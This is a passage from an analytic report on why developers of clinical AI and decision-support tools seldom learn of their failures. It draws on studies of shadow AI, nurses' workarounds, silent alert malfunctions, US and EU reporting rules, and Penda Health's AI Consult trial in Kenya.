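Some clinicians who ignore the approved tool use "shadow AI", meaning unapproved AI tools used for real work, often on a personal phone. *Clinicians wouldn’t ‘just try’ an experimental drug — so why AI?* (Fulcher, 2026) describes how this might happen. As a newly qualified pharmacist, Fulcher once took a call at 1 a.m. from an intensive care doctor who had an urgent question about treatment and dosing and did not want to wake the consultant. They searched separately for half an hour and then compared answers. Fulcher admits that an AI research tool would be hard to resist in the same position today.

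The hospital's audit trail does not include a consultation of that kind. Staff wanted AI help and got it faster elsewhere, but the approved tool's log would show only that the tool was little used that night. Its developer could easily conclude that staff had no difficult questions, or preferred to answer them without AI.

Fulcher works for Wolters Kluwer, which sells decision support, and so has an interest in hospitals buying approved tools. The article explains why shadow AI would be hard to see but gives no figures on how common it is. Any such figure would depend heavily on clinicians admitting to something their employer may forbid.

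Hospitals may permit some of the outside tools that clinicians use. Clinicians in the Texas focus groups talked about OpenEvidence, an AI tool that summarises medical research in answer to their questions. Ulizio and colleagues report that clinicians use it as a "nonjudgmental colleague", perhaps because a junior doctor can ask it something basic without embarrassment. Nothing in their account suggests that the hospitals had banned it. But even when an outside tool is approved, the developer of the hospital's own tool doesn't receive the question, the answer or the clinician's reaction.

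New laws may make some of this use visible. Texas now requires health care workers to disclose any use of AI for diagnosis. A disclosure would show that a clinician used AI, but not necessarily which approved tool the clinician bypassed, or why.

### Patients who never reached the tool

A clinician can also keep the patient away from the tool. The best-known example comes from the Thai clinics where poor lighting hampered Google's eye-screening tool. Thailand had about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million patients with diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The tool could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed the nurses who used the tool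 at 11 clinics.

The lighting mattered because Google had designed the model to reject poor pictures, and nurses often had to work fast. The model rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Nurses sometimes tried to retake or edit the picture until the software accepted it. A log of uploads would show a bad picture followed by a good one, which could look like a nurse learning to use the camera.

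Some nurses went further and discouraged patients from taking part in the study. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that the nurses worried about the time, cost and travel that an on-the-spot referral could mean for the patient. The tool has no record of these patients. Emma Beede, the lead researcher, told MIT Technology Review that patients did not much care whether a human or an AI read their images, so the low numbers are weak evidence that patients distrusted a diagnosis by computer.

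The missing patients also distort the statistics. If 100 people are eligible and a nurse talks 20 of them out of screening, the tool's log shows 80 patients, all screened, so use appears complete. Only the clinic's list of patients with diabetes would reveal the gap. Accuracy figures have the same limitation. In Thailand's national programme, a deep-learning system was 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients, according to *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*. A result like that may be sound for the people in the study, but it can't include anyone a nurse had persuaded not to take part.

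In this case the researchers were in the clinics and could respond. Beede (2020) explains in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* that they stopped referring patients automatically when an image was rejected, and instead had eye specialists first review the image alongside the patient's records. The project survived its early problems, and Google Research now counts more than a million screenings with its partners in India, Thailand and Australia.

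### Muted alarms and abandoned accounts

Switching a tool off may leave less evidence than expected. Some nurses in the bar-code study muted the scanner's alarm for fear of disturbing patients. Others left the computer cart in the corridor, because it was too large for the room or plugged into the wall, and took only the scanner in. If they then scanned the wrong patient, the warning appeared on a screen they could not see. In both cases the software had issued the alert, so the alert log would make it seem that the nurse had received it.

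When someone stops using a tool altogether, the log shows only the last date of use. The researchers could identify the two doctors who dropped out of the Stanford pilot because they knew who had enrolled and invited them to an interview. In routine use, a developer would have trouble telling a doctor who gave up on the tool from one who moved to another hospital. The figures also look better when the least satisfied doctors leave, because average use goes up even though the remaining doctors haven't changed their habits.

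### Acceptance without scrutiny

Whether a clinician weighs the advice and agrees with it or accepts it unread, the log entry is the same and shows no override. Unread acceptance may be the worst case in the table for oversight, because if the advice is wrong, nothing stops it from reaching the patient.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a log entry of this kind can leave out. The researchers asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four real sepsis patients from old hospital records. For each patient, the clinicians chose whether to start, increase, reduce or stop intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. They decided the first case without AI advice. For the other three, they also saw a recommendation from a model that had learned from past patients which treatments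 seemed to reduce deaths. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what doctors had most often done for similar patients, and nobody could say for certain which treatment was best.

Clinicians who saw the model's recommendation made the same choice about 42% of the time, and those who had not seen it did so 33% of the time. Most of the agreement would therefore probably have happened without the model. The nine-point difference could also be chance, because the comparison includes only 24 decisions made without advice. A hospital log would show only the 42%, because nobody records what clinicians would have done on their own.

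The recordings showed that seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. In three of their 21 decisions, they did not even mention it, although it was on the screen. Three others either followed it completely or rejected it, depending on how sure they already were. Two took at least part of the advice every time. The remaining twelve took the parts they found convincing and changed or postponed the rest, which the researchers call negotiating.

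Doctors who followed the model's recommendation did so for very different reasons. One had already decided, and said that the recommendation "made me feel better about that decision". A second was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and was content to let the model decide. A third looked at the model's score for each treatment and said, "Well then I'm gonna have to go with that." All three decisions could appear as acceptances in a log that recorded only whether the treatment matched the advice. We can infer little about the model's influence from the first doctor's choice, or about its accuracy from the third's, since the score was the model's own estimate.

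Conversely, a log would show some of the negotiators rejecting advice that they partly accepted. One was willing to give the vasopressor that the model recommended, but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Software that compared the advice with the next order would record a rejection. If the clinician started the drug two hours later, the log might not link it to the advice.

Asking clinicians to rate the advice would not have shown how much they followed it either. When the researchers added a chart of the measurements that most influenced the model's assessment of the patient, clinicians rated its advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale but did not follow it noticeably more often.

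Acceptance rates also depend on who uses the tool. Sivaraman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed AI advice whether it was good or bad, while novices relied too much on wrong advice. The same software could therefore have a higher acceptance rate on a ward staffed by trainees than on one staffed by senior doctors. A developer comparing the two rates might conclude that the software worked better for the trainees' patients.

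People can rely too heavily on the absence of an alarm as well as on a tool's advice. Koppel and colleagues found that some nurses stopped comparing the label with the order before scanning because they trusted the scanner to sound an alarm if anything was wrong. When no alarm sounded, the log recorded a successful check but not that the nurse had skipped the comparison.

Software that drafts replies to patients' messages raises the same difficulty. A doctor may send a draft unedited because she read it closely and found nothing to correct, or because she has forty messages left and barely looked at it. If the developer counts unedited drafts as good ones, it will count the draft as good in either case.

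## Why developers do not hear about failures

A developer whose logs reveal little could still learn about a tool's mistakes from clinicians' complaints, but a study of nurses' everyday problems suggests that clinicians would seldom complain. The study was published long before hospitals had today's AI tools.

### Problems that nurses solved themselves

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) describes what 26 nurses at nine hospitals did when something went wrong. Tucker spent 239 hours watching them. With one exception, the researchers chose hospitals known for excellent nursing, so poor nursing is an unlikely explanation for the results.

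They counted 194 failures. In 166 of these, which they call problems, the nurse could not carry on as planned because something was missing, late, broken or in the way. The other 28 were errors, in which someone did a task wrongly or needlessly. One patient had already prepared for a colonoscopy when a specialist reviewed her case and cancelled it. The true number of errors was probably higher, because Tucker saw the work from the nurses' side and people don't notice their own mistakes while making them.

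For 93% of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue the patient's care. A night nurse who ran out of clean linen took some from another unit. Harvard Gazette's *When problem-solving is a problem* (2002) mentions nurses who repeatedly searched the nursery for security tags that had fallen off newborns' ankles. Only 7% of responses drew attention to the problem in a way that might stop it from happening again, and Tucker and Edmondson included even those where the nurse just told a manager or the person responsible.

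In one of the exceptions, an inexperienced intensive care nurse had moved a two-year-old to the cancer ward without taking him off his specialised bed. When intensive care asked for the bed back, the cancer nurse returned it and also phoned the other unit's manager to explain what had happened. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

The nurse who fetched linen from another unit got her patients clean sheets, so she had no reason to mention the shortage in their records. Nobody else learned of it, including whoever stocked the linen cupboard, and the other unit was now short. A less resourceful nurse might have left the beds unchanged until someone complained. The clinical officer in Nairobi treated the patient correctly, which similarly hid AI Consult's mistake.

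Tucker and Edmondson estimated that nurses lost an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift to these repairs, and that this cost a 200-bed hospital about $256,000 a year. But the lost time was spread in small amounts over many people and many causes, so a manager would have had trouble spotting it.

The nurses worked hard. Nine of the ten whom Tucker watched for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. In interviews with 12 nurses, 70% said their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions on their own. Most who talked about working around an obstacle said they found it satisfying. One nurse said colleagues used to suggest changes but had stopped because no one seemed to listen. When nurses did need help, they usually asked someone they were close to rather than the person best placed to fix the cause. Likewise, a clinician annoyed by an alert might ask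 a friend on the ward and learn a quick way to get rid of it.

The 93% figure does not apply directly to decision support, because none of the failures was bad advice from software and about a third of the observation took place in one 47-bed hospital. An observer could also miss a complaint that a nurse made later or had made the week before. Bad advice might be easier to report than missing linen if the screen has a button for it, but it can also be harder to notice.

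### How 40 failures can become one report

A simple formula shows how these losses accumulate:

Reports received = visits × failure rate × share of failing cases where the tool is consulted × share noticed × share recorded × share forwarded

A failing case is a visit in which the tool gives bad advice, or would have if the clinician had asked. Each later share is calculated from only the cases left after the previous step. The values below are illustrative, although 22% is close to the share of visits in which Penda's clinicians used the first version of AI Consult.

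| Step | Share | Cases left |
|---|---|---|
| Patients visit the clinic | | 1,000 |
| The tool fails, or would fail if consulted | 4% | 40 |
| The clinician consults the tool | 22% | 8.8 |
| The clinician notices the failure | 70% | 6.2 |
| The clinician records it | 31% | 1.9 |
| Someone forwards the record to the developer | 50% | 1.0 |

On average, the developer hears about roughly one failure in 40. If each visit is independent of the others, there is a 38% chance that the developer hears about none of them. The last two steps together let through about 15% of the failures that clinicians notice, which is twice the rate at which Tucker and Edmondson's nurses raised their problems, so these numbers are not especially pessimistic.

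Because the formula multiplies the shares, doubling any one of them doubles the number of reports. But a better reporting form can only help with failures that clinicians notice. If they recorded all of these and someone forwarded every record, the developer would receive about six reports. In the other 34 cases, the clinician either did not open the tool or did not see that it was wrong.

One report may be enough if all 40 failures have the same cause. For example, if AI Consult misjudges every oxygen reading of 95% in Nairobi, a single clear complaint could lead Penda to correct the prompt. Missing reports matter more when the failures differ, as they often will with a language model, which can misread an abbreviation in one visit and a brand name in the next.

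The number of reports is also a poor guide to whether a tool is improving. A tool that fails in 8% of visits would produce the same single report if its hospital forwarded only a quarter of the records. A hospital that starts to take complaints seriously will send more of them, so the developer may think the software has gotten worse.

### Avoiding the cases that a tool gets wrong

The calculation above assumes that clinicians consult the tool as often when it would fail as when it would not. They may instead learn its weaknesses. Imagine that clinicians still consult it in 22% of visits overall, but in only 10% of the cases where it would fail. Of the 220 visits with a consultation, four are now failing cases:

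Failure rate among consulted cases = (10% × 4%) ÷ 22% ≈ 1.8%

The tool is as bad as before, but its apparent failure rate has dropped by more than half. The number of reports has also fallen by more than half, to fewer than one for every 2,000 visits.

When clinicians stop using a tool for the conditions it handles badly, its failure rate falls, which could easily look like progress. Suppose that in the first months they try the tool on everything, and it fails in 4% of the visits where they use it. By the end of the year they have stopped asking it about those conditions, and the failure rate is 1.8%. A developer who released an update in the summer would probably credit the update. The old rate would return when a new doctor arrived who did not know what to avoid, or when the clinic made the tool run automatically in every visit, as Penda did with the second version of AI Consult.

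Selection can also make a tool look worse than it is. Penda's clinicians might not press the button when a case was familiar. If a tool fails mostly in unfamiliar cases, and clinicians consult it in 40% of the visits where it would fail, its failure rate among consulted cases is 7.3%. A developer who sees only the consulted cases cannot tell which of these situations applies.

User ratings are selected twice, because clinicians choose both when to use the tool and which replies to rate. This is one reason to be cautious about the 99.5% positive ratings for AI Consult. To estimate the failure rate across all visits, someone would have to run the tool in shadow mode during visits where nobody asked for advice, and then judge its output.

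### Alerts that stopped appearing

Clinicians are much less likely to notice when an alert fails to appear than when bad advice is on the screen.

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) examines four malfunctions at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. One involved amiodarone, a heart rhythm drug that can damage the thyroid. An alert was supposed to remind doctors to test thyroid function in patients who had taken the drug for at least a year. Someone changed the drug's identification number in another computer system, but the alert's rule kept looking for the old one.

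The fault left doctors without some of the reminders for more than three years, from November 2009 to February 2013, according to ThinkReliability (2016), a consultancy that analyses the causes of failures. Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* reports that the study's lead author noticed the fault by chance while demonstrating the system. The team then examined how all 201 alerts were firing and found the other three malfunctions, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS malfunctions widespread, often undetected*.

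Understandably, doctors did not report the problem. The change affected only patients who started the drug afterwards, and they would not have been due for a reminder until a year later. The alert presumably still appeared for patients whose records contained the old number, so it became rarer gradually. A doctor who saw no reminder could reasonably assume that the patient's tests were up to date.

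In the second silent failure, an alert about testing children for lead stopped appearing after someone edited its rule by mistake. The other two malfunctions produced unwanted alerts. A software upgrade set off many false warnings, and a fault in an outside drug classification made the system recommend antiplatelet drugs, such as aspirin, for patients who were already taking one.

Wright and colleagues also surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospitals' clinical software. Of those who replied, 93% had experienced at least one malfunction, and about two-thirds experienced them at least once a year. The survey was preliminary, and officers who had seen malfunctions may have been more likely to reply. But they could report only the malfunctions that someone had found.

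Similar faults occurred at other hospitals. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2017), a larger study, collects 68 cases from 14 American sites. At one medical centre, an alert reminded doctors to check blood levels of carbamazepine in patients who had taken it for a year. When a new brand, Equetro, came on the market, staff added it to the list of drugs that doctors could order but not to the alert's rule. Doctors therefore got no reminder for patients on Equetro, although it is the same drug.

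In these 68 cases, user reports were the most common way that malfunctions came to light, so some clinicians do contact the help desk. But most of the cases came from interviews in which staff described malfunctions they already knew about, and that method favours faults that somebody had reported. Missing alerts were common even in this collection. They probably make up a larger share of all malfunctions than of these cases, because users can seldom report an alert they have never seen.

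To find unreported malfunctions, the researchers plotted how often each alert appeared per day at four organisations over at least a year. They looked for sudden jumps, spikes and drops, and asked the organisation about each one. Some had an innocent explanation, such as a seasonal alert that staff had deliberately switched off, but several were previously unknown faults. *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record* (Kassakian, Yackel and colleagues, 2017) applied the same idea to 226 alert rules. It used both expert inspection of the graphs and statistical process control, which flags counts outside the range expected from normal variation.

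Counting alerts can reveal failures that nobody reports. It works best for abrupt changes. A gradual decline, like that of the amiodarone alert, is harder to spot, and an alert built incorrectly from the start shows no change at all. Counts would also miss most bad advice from a language model. AI Consult, for example, replies whenever a clinician asks, whether or not the reply is sensible.

Sometimes clinicians described the fault in writing, but the message did not reach the developers. Miliard's *How 'cranky comments' can help spot CDS alert errors* reports five malfunctions at Partners HealthCare, the hospital group that included Brigham and Women's. A student researcher discovered them by chance while reading the reasons clinicians had typed when overriding alerts. One clinician had written "Inappropriate warning as K is 4.3", meaning that the patient's potassium was normal. Others wrote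 "You are stupid" and "cyclosporine is eye drops!"

These clinicians did more than most by noticing the mistake and recording it, and their comments helped the researchers repair the rules. But the hospital kept override reasons for audits and did not normally send them to the people who maintained the alerts, so the share forwarded in the formula above was close to zero until the student started reading the comments.

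The complaint about eye drops points to a recurring fault. Eye drops put little of a drug into the bloodstream, so a warning about its effects on the rest of the body may not apply. In *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022) found nine malfunctions related to the route by which patients take a medicine, including both unnecessary and missing alerts. A common cause was that the alert's list of routes included some that do not carry the drug through the whole body.

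Many of these faults began after the tool was in use. A pharmacy introduced a new code, or a hospital upgraded its software, and nobody checked which alerts depended on the old version. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* adds changes in medical recommendations, hospital policy and ways of working to these causes. David Bates, one of the researchers on the Boston study, argued in Health Data Management's *Malfunctions are common with clinical decision support systems* that more regulation would not help, since it would mostly affect what vendors deliver. That is a fair objection to relying on checks before sale, but a weaker one to rules that require hospitals and developers to monitor a tool in use and tell each other what they find.

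### Formal reporting in the United States

Reporting rules for medical devices could in principle make up for clinicians' silence. If the Nairobi visit had happened in Denver, which is about 1,600 metres above sea level, and the patient had recovered after the clinician disregarded the mistaken oxygen warning, would anyone have had to tell the developer or a regulator?

The table gives the answer under the American rules and the EU's AI Act, assuming they cover the tool. The Act calls the developer the "provider."

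| Channel | Status in December 2026 | Does disregarded advice trigger a report if nobody is harmed? |
|---|---|---|
| US device reports from manufacturers | In force | Only if the manufacturer learns of a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again |
| US device reports from hospitals | In force | No |
| FDA consultation on real-world performance | Closed on 1 December 2025 | No, because it created no duties |
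| AI Act, Article 26 (deployers) | Applies from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices | Not by itself, but it does if the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk |
| AI Act, Article 72 (providers' monitoring) | Applies since 2 August 2026 on paper, but the rules defining its high-risk systems do not yet apply | No, although the provider must collect data on performance |
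| AI Act, Article 73 (serious incidents) | The same as Article 72 | No |

In 2016 the US Congress exempted certain decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, provided that, among other conditions, clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves. Simple reminders such as the one for amiodarone may well fall outside device reporting requirements.

When a tool does count as a device, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that the tool may have caused or contributed to. Hospitals may also report malfunctions but don't have to. The Denver hospital therefore has no duty to report the oxygen advice.

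The manufacturer's duty is broader, because it includes malfunctions that have not yet hurt anyone. A recommendation for ten times the correct dose might qualify even if a clinician ignored it, but an unnecessary referral probably would not, since it is unlikely to kill or seriously injure a patient. However, the manufacturer can report only what it knows, and neither the clinician nor the hospital has to tell it about a dangerous recommendation that did no harm. A small number of official reports about a device is therefore weak evidence that its advice is good.

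The FDA has shown interest in a more active approach, asking the public on 30 September 2025 how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use. Newberger (2025), in *Request for Comments*, quotes its interest in "strategies for identifying and managing performance drift", meaning a decline in how well a device works as patients or practices change. The topics listed in *FDA Looks for Real-World Performance Data on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (In Compliance Magazine) also include what should trigger closer monitoring and how people interact with the AI. A sharp rise in how often clinicians disregard the AI's advice would be relevant to both.

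Monitoring for drift would catch some failures without clinicians' help, but it might miss the one in Denver. The tool has been wrong about oxygen there since its first day, and neither the patients' readings nor its replies have changed, so there is no drift to detect. Someone who knows about altitude has to review the advice or hear about the error from a clinician.

American rules for certified health-record software have also covered exporting users' feedback on some decision-support tools, but users' feedback may not be sent to anyone even when the software can export it.

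### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act goes further on paper, because it gives duties to the organisation that uses a tool as well as to its maker. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a hospital to monitor how a high-risk system operates and to inform the provider "where relevant", but it does not specify whether a pattern of disregarded advice is relevant. If the hospital has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may present a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend use of the tool.

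That last requirement protects patients, but it may also discourage a hospital from reaching the conclusion. A department that depends on the tool every day has an incentive to treat a few odd recommendations as minor. The hospital also cannot act on problems that its clinicians have not reported, and Article 26 does not require a doctor to record that the tool's advice was wrong.

The hospital must also keep any of the tool's automatic logs that it controls for at least six months. This would help with a fault that someone finds quickly. But the amiodarone alert in Boston was faulty for 39 months, so a hospital that kept logs only for the minimum period would have deleted most of the record by the time anyone investigated.

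Article 72 is the more promising provision for harmless failures because it applies even when no one has been injured. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires providers to actively and systematically collect data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout their lifetime. A provider could cite this duty when asking hospitals for overrides, comments and figures on non-use. But the article refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and it does not mention disregarded advice. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. If the template includes a question about how often users reject or ignore the advice, providers will at least have to consider it, although they will not have to use the template.

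Article 73 requires serious incidents to be reported, and the Act defines these by their results, such as death or serious harm to a person's health. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes this duty as the core of the EU's surveillance of AI systems after sale. The European Commission (2025) says in its draft guidance that the Act does not require reports of mere "incidents". The needless referral that a clinician ignored would be one of those at most. The reporting deadlines, normally 15 days or 10 after a death, do not help either, because they start only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident.

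The duty is narrower still for medical devices, whose providers only have to report breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, such as laws against discrimination, under the European Commission's *Article 73*. Injuries come under the EU's separate rules for medical devices, which do cover some near misses, because an incident can count as serious if it might have led to death or a grave decline in someone's health. But the manufacturer makes the report, so, as in the United States, it first has to learn of the incident.

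Most of these rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 26. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not postpone Articles 72 and 73, but those articles apply only to high-risk systems, and the EU also delayed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. As of December 2026, Articles 72 and 73 therefore seem to have little practical effect on hospital tools.

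Even after August 2028, many older tools may stay outside these rules. If a type of medical AI system is already on the market by then, the Act will generally cover it only after its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include those in some public hospitals, must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Developers of other older tools will take on the Act's monitoring duties if they fix a fault through a major redesign, but not if they leave it alone.

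## Measuring disregarded advice: two versions of AI Consult in Kenya

An organisation that stores both a tool's advice and the patient's notes can measure how often clinicians disregard the advice, even if none of them complains. Penda Health stores both for AI Consult. In 2024 its usage logs recorded little more than button presses and thumbs-up ratings, so Penda could tell almost nothing from them about whether clinicians followed the advice. In 2025 Penda found a much better measure and began ranking clinicians by it. The ranking gave clinicians a reason to improve their scores even when the tool was wrong.

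### Button presses and ratings

Obong'o and colleagues found that clinicians used the first version of AI Consult in an average of 21.7% of visits, with use rising from 4% to 47% over eight months in 2024. Clinicians could choose a type of advice, such as a short summary or a detailed critique.

Korom and colleagues put adoption of the same version at about 60% of visits, but they do not specify the months or the kinds of visit. Their figure may be compatible with the 47% from Obong'o and colleagues, who seem to have counted nearly every visit to Penda. In early 2025, about a third of visits were not ordinary consultations, for example because the patient only wanted a laboratory test or an over-the-counter medicine. If the share was similar in 2024, 47% of all visits would be about 70% of ordinary consultations.

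Agweyu and colleagues counted only clinical consultations and found 46.8% adoption for July to September. Adoption also varied widely by clinic. In September, clinicians used the tool in 80.6% of consultations at Kangemi and 40.7% at Umoja 2. An adoption figure for the whole network therefore means little without the dates and types of consultation it covers.

Clinicians rated 31% of the replies. Of these roughly 23,000 ratings, 99.5% were positive and about 120 were negative.

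The physician reviewers in the study by Agweyu and colleagues were more critical than the clinicians. They examined only the detailed type of reply, which clinicians requested about 11,400 times over the eight months, and found a potentially harmful recommendation in 7.8% of their sample. If that rate held for all detailed replies, nearly 900 contained such a recommendation, and clinicians would have rated about 275 of these if they rated them as often as other replies. Yet clinicians gave only about 120 negative ratings across all types of reply. Either many of the potentially harmful replies received a thumbs-up, or clinicians rated them less often than other replies.

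A thumbs-up was not necessarily a mistake. The reviewers considered 86% of the replies helpful, and a long reply can contain one bad suggestion among several good ones. But anyone who relied on the ratings to find dangerous advice would have missed most of it.

Ratings also don't show what the clinician did next, since a clinician could like the reply, press thumbs-up and still change nothing. In 62% of the visits they examined, the reviewers saw no change to the notes that they could attribute to the tool. Sometimes no change was needed, but in 362 of the 1,469 visits the clinician continued with a plan that the reviewers considered risky, even though the tool's reply contained helpful guidance.

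In the same study, clinicians followed 22% of the beneficial advice and 58% of the harmful advice. These rates aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that clinicians preferred bad advice. Following good advice meant changing the plan. In most of the gravest cases, however, the AI's reply had failed to object to a mistake, for instance by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the notes, and the mistake stayed in the final notes if the clinician did nothing.

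When Penda's staff audited 100 uses of the first version, they too found many cases in which the clinician had not acted on correct and practical advice. This was one reason for building a version that did not wait for clinicians to ask.

### Counting unresolved alerts

The second version ran on every visit by a clinician with access to it, which made it possible to measure responses to its most serious warnings. The measurement has four steps:

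1. When the clinician finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to the language model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.
2. If the colour is red, the clinician has to acknowledge the warning, and can then change the notes or leave them alone.
3. If the clinician makes a change, the software sends the notes again and logs the new colour.
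4. After the visit, Penda checks the last colour in each category, such as history, diagnosis or treatment. If any of them is red, the visit counts as unresolved.

The unresolved-alert rate, which Penda calls the "left in red" rate, is the share of visits that end this way:

Unresolved-alert rate = visits with a red final colour in at least one category ÷ all visits

In one visit, a clinician prescribed the antibiotic metronidazole to a 17-month-old with diarrhoea. AI Consult gave a red warning because nothing in the notes suggested the kind of infection the drug treats, and the clinician removed the prescription. The visit counted as resolved if the next assessment was yellow or green and no other category ended in red. It would have counted as unresolved if the clinician had closed the warning and kept the prescription.

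Unlike a thumbs-up, this measure depends on what the clinician wrote after the warning, and it requires no extra work. But on its own it cannot show the effect of the warnings, because some would disappear even if nobody saw them. For example, a clinician might add a missing detail a minute later because it was the next thing to type.

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. The study includes 57 clinicians with access and 49 without. For those without access, the software ran in shadow mode, analysing the notes at the same points and logging the colours but displaying nothing. Their unresolved-alert rate provides the necessary comparison, because it shows how often visits end in red when clinicians cannot see the warnings.

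Shadow mode also keeps the comparison informative when the tool changes. If Penda made the red threshold more lenient, the unresolved-alert rate would fall even if clinicians treated patients exactly as before, but it would fall in both groups.

The two groups were not fully separate, because clinicians with and without access worked in the same clinics. One clinician reported that better notes had a "ripple effect" on colleagues without the tool. If so, the comparison would slightly understate the tool's influence.

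### From no difference to half as many

At first, the warnings made almost no difference to how often clinicians left visits in red. The unresolved-alert rate was between 35% and 40% both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who could not. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally good, so bad advice did not seem to be the main explanation.

Clinicians' ratings were far more positive. In the first two weeks, about 87% of their ratings of the second version were thumbs-up. If Penda had relied on ratings, it might have concluded that the launch was going well.

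After Penda improved the software and began coaching clinicians, the rate fell to 20% among those with access. It stayed at about 40% in the shadow group. Out of every 100 visits, then, about 40 would have ended with an unresolved warning if clinicians had not seen the warnings, and only 20 did:

(40 − 20) ÷ 40 = 50%

Clinicians resolved roughly half the warnings they would otherwise have left. This is approximate because the rate counts visits rather than warnings. If a clinician resolves two of three red warnings, the visit still counts as unresolved.

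Clinicians also learned to avoid some warnings before they appeared. Among those with access, the share of visits in which any category was red when first assessed fell from 45% to 35%, while in the shadow group it stayed between 45% and 50%. If clinicians with access had been no better than the shadow group at clearing these early reds, about 30% of their visits would still have ended in red. This suggests that about half of the 20-point difference came from avoiding warnings and half from responding to them, but the estimate is crude because a category can also turn red later in the visit.

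Treatment improved as well. Physicians reviewed the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with access made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.0% more errors to 11.1% fewer, so the tool may have had no effect. From March they made 12.7% fewer (95% confidence interval 6.8% to 18.3%). That is about seven fewer visits with a treatment error per 100.

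It is unclear how much of the later improvement was due to coaching, because the software had also improved, clinicians had gained experience, and Penda had no comparison group that used the improved tool without coaching. The reduction in test-ordering errors, however, shrank from 13.8% in the first month to 10.3% later, although a change that small could easily be chance.

OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse and report it. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and the company selected the physicians who judged the visits. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says the company also advised Penda on developing the tool. Both organisations therefore had an interest in a good result. Random assignment and blinded reviewers make it harder for that interest to affect the results. The researchers published their analysis code but withheld the patient data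 for privacy reasons, so outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

### What Penda learned by watching

An unresolved alert can mean that the clinician did not see the warning, did not read it, or read it and decided not to follow it. To find out which, Penda needed to observe its clinicians and talk to them.

The slow replies that staff noticed while watching clinicians are one example. The software slowed as simultaneous requests to OpenAI's model increased, and Penda had to rebuild the code. The unresolved-alert rate did not distinguish warnings that arrived after the decision from warnings that the clinician had ignored.

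Faster software could not help clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit, so Penda coached them to write during it, which was a major change for some. Penda had earlier considered running the tool only when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. It learned in testing that warnings at that point were awkward, because the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back.

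Other warnings concerned missing information that clinicians did not need. Early on, the tool flagged when a child's blood pressure was missing, although Penda does not routinely measure it in children. A clinician who followed normal practice could not easily clear such a warning. Penda edited the prompt to stop these warnings and accept shorter patient histories, but kept the red warning for missing vital signs that clinicians do need.

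In some cases, nobody could establish whether the clinician had seen the warning. One patient who died during the first month was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts that correctly recommended oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. But red alerts were not reliably visible at the time, and the software did not yet record whether clinicians acknowledged them, so the clinician may have rejected the advice or never seen it.

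Penda also tried to persuade clinicians to take the warnings seriously. At training sessions, clinical leaders presented real visits in which a colleague had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. Each clinic had a respected clinician who helped the others use the tool, and clinicians received weekly coaching. Penda publicly recognised clinicians who used it well.

Finally, it told each clinician with access their own unresolved-alert rate and which tenth of their colleagues that rate placed them in. Many were surprised by their position. This may have helped, but it started alongside the other changes, so the study cannot isolate its effect.

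The average also obscures the fact that some clinicians did not keep improving. Korom and colleagues ranked clinicians from the lowest rate of unresolved alerts to the highest. The rate fell from 20% to zero at the 10th percentile, and it also fell considerably at the 25th, 50th and 75th. At the 90th percentile, among the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved, it rose again towards the end. The researchers suspect that these clinicians were generally disengaged. That is plausible, but some of them may have had good reasons to disagree, or more patients whom the tool misjudged, and the rate alone is not enough to rule this out.

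### Whether red means wrong

The unresolved-alert rate is a good measure of poor care only if red warnings usually correspond to real mistakes. Korom and colleagues tested this by comparing the final colour in each category with the physicians' judgment of the same visit. The table gives the share of visits in which the physicians found an error.

| Category | Final colour red | Final colour yellow | Final colour green |
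|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33.3% | 22.7% | 14.5% |
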